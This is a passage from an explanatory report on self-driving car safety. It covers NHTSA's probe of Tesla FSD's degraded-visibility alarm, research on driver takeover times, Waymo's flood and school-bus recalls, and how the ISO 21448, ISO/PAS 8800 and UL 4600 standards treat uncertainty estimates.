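Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while a human driver remains responsible. It relies on cameras alone, so glare, fog or dust can leave it with little usable information. Tesla therefore added an alarm that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver.

NHTSA began investigating this alarm in October 2024, after four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its vision, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

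This case is closer than the others to the problem of a missed failure, because the perception system and its alarm failed together. A camera image washed out by the sun may contain no sign of the car ahead, and the driving software may then plan a path as if the road were clear. If the alarm also classifies the image as usable, the driver gets no warning. The summaries contain no confidence values, so we can't tell from them whether the driving software was overconfident or acted despite high uncertainty.

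Tesla began developing an update to the alarm in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. The agency is concerned about both the original version of Tesla's alarm and the updated one. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

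The investigation then turned to the kind of data that this report has found missing elsewhere. In a letter of 2 July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked Tesla for:

- the confidence threshold that triggers each alert to the driver;
- the time from the first appearance of an obstruction to its detection, and from detection to the alert;
- the number of correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections for two versions of the detector;
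- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or airborne dust;
- any increase in missed detections caused by changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking.

Answers were due by 12 August 2026. Engineers could use the counts to calculate how often the detector misses degraded vision, and the time intervals to judge whether its warnings leave drivers enough time to react.

### How long people need to take over

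Most driving studies measure takeover time from the takeover request to the driver's first steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in different experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20 seconds. People reacted faster in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover. They reacted more slowly when holding a device or looking away from the road.

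These times are longer than many estimates for drivers who are already in control. Exponent's analysis for Cruise cites 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers who expect a hazard, and 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night.

In Tempe, the car would have travelled about 54 metres during a takeover time of 2.7 seconds. According to the police, it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so stopping would have taken about another 22 metres. An alert therefore had to sound about 76 metres, or roughly four seconds, before the point of impact. The software had detected the pedestrian by then, but it had labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, so an alert that waited for a stable classification would have come too late.

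The mean is also a poor basis for design because many drivers need longer, and a driver's first movement of the wheel may be wrong. Most of the pooled experiments used simulators, where participants know something is likely to happen. The Tempe operator had been supervising the car for 19 minutes when it hit the pedestrian. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

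The form of the alert matters too. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster with sounds or vibrations than with visual alerts alone. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in a 2024 update. The change may have made the alert less annoying, but it probably also made it easier to miss. When an alert comes just before the crash, as in some of the Tesla cases, its form makes little difference.

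### Waymo: detecting a problem and driving on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the water carried it into a creek. The taxi had detected the flooded road but continued at a reduced speed, according to the recall notice cited in Navarro and Clayton's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) gives the road's speed limit as 40 mph (64 km/h).

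NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect in similar terms. On faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable. This is weak evidence of overconfident perception, because the car detected the water. It may have underestimated the depth, or its rules may have required only slowing, regardless of the estimated depth. In either case, a better flood detector would not help unless the car also responded correctly to what it detected.

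A car that slows down for a flooded lane can still float away, although slowing is a reasonable response to a puddle, and stopping for every puddle on a fast road would be dangerous. While engineers worked on a permanent fix, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the 3,791 recalled vehicles, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). An advantage of weather limits is that they don't depend on the car's judgement of each flooded lane.

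A second Waymo problem concerns stopped school buses, which drivers must not pass while the stop arm is out. Waymo said it completed a software fix on 17 November 2025, but most of the incidents in a new investigation happened later. NHTSA opened the investigation, which covers 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

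In one case in Austin, Texas, a driverless taxi stopped behind a school bus, received help from a human operator in Michigan, and then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The taxi had evidently detected some reason to stop, but the public account doesn't show whether it had recognised the arms, what question the operator received or what the operator could see. Driverless cars commonly use remote operators as a fallback, but this case shows that consulting one doesn't guarantee a safe decision.

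### How much these cases say about imitation learning

Tesla claims publicly, and more directly than any other company, that its software learned to drive from people. It says that since version 12, its city driving software has been a single neural network trained on millions of video clips, which replaced hand-written driving rules. The fatal crash in the NHTSA investigation happened in November 2023, before most customers received version 12 in 2024, so it probably involved an earlier design.

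Waymo's published work on imitation includes ChauffeurNet (2018), a planner trained on recorded human driving. Its researchers found that imitation alone was not enough and added artificial examples of mistakes and collisions. This work doesn't establish which parts of the recalled taxis learned by imitation. Cruise's filing describes a deep-learning model that predicted how other road users would move, but the description of its planner is largely blacked out. The NTSB's description of Uber's car includes a planned route and fixed rules for each class of object, but doesn't mention imitation.

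A model that predicts other people's movements also learns from what people did, so it can have some of the same weaknesses as a model that imitates drivers. Ordinary traffic provides few examples of a car throwing a pedestrian sideways. This could explain why Cruise's software did not anticipate the pedestrian's path, but the published analysis doesn't identify gaps in the training data as a cause.

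Public records often contain even less about perception. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that a Tesla had its driver assistance engaged when it crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed a man, but the public data leave out important details. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe similar problems with redacted federal records. A record that a system was engaged doesn't show what it detected or whether it caused the crash.

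These cases also do not give a failure rate. Investigators start from crashes and complaints, so they seldom examine drives in which the software's uncertainty was high and the car stopped in time. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it has asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode. Even those figures would not include the distance driven in glare or fog, which is needed to calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

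### What the safety standards ask for

Conventional vehicle safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a broken sensor, but two self-driving cars apparently caused harm while working as built. Uber's system reported no sensor or system failures during the Tempe trip, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the Cruise crash.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, addresses this kind of hazard. The standard requires developers to identify conditions, such as glare for a camera, in which a function that works as designed can still be unsafe. They must also look for hazardous situations they don't yet know about and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer who relies on an uncertainty alarm to control such a risk therefore has to test the alarm under those conditions too.

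ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends this approach to components that use machine learning. It covers the choice of training data, testing, and monitoring after release. A developer can use an uncertainty estimate in the safety argument, but has to support it with evidence, as with any other component. For Tesla's alarm, that evidence would include the data NHTSA has requested on missed detections in fog, glare and dust.

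UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Developers must also define measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the vehicle is in use. For example, a developer who claims that the car recognises stopped school buses would need to count the buses it passes illegally, and should review the safety case if that count rises.

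None of the three standards sets a maximum calibration error or prescribes a method for estimating uncertainty. Developers are free to use better methods, but they can also follow a standard's process and still choose a threshold that fails on the road. Whether the threshold is good enough depends on the quality of the evidence and on the people who review it.
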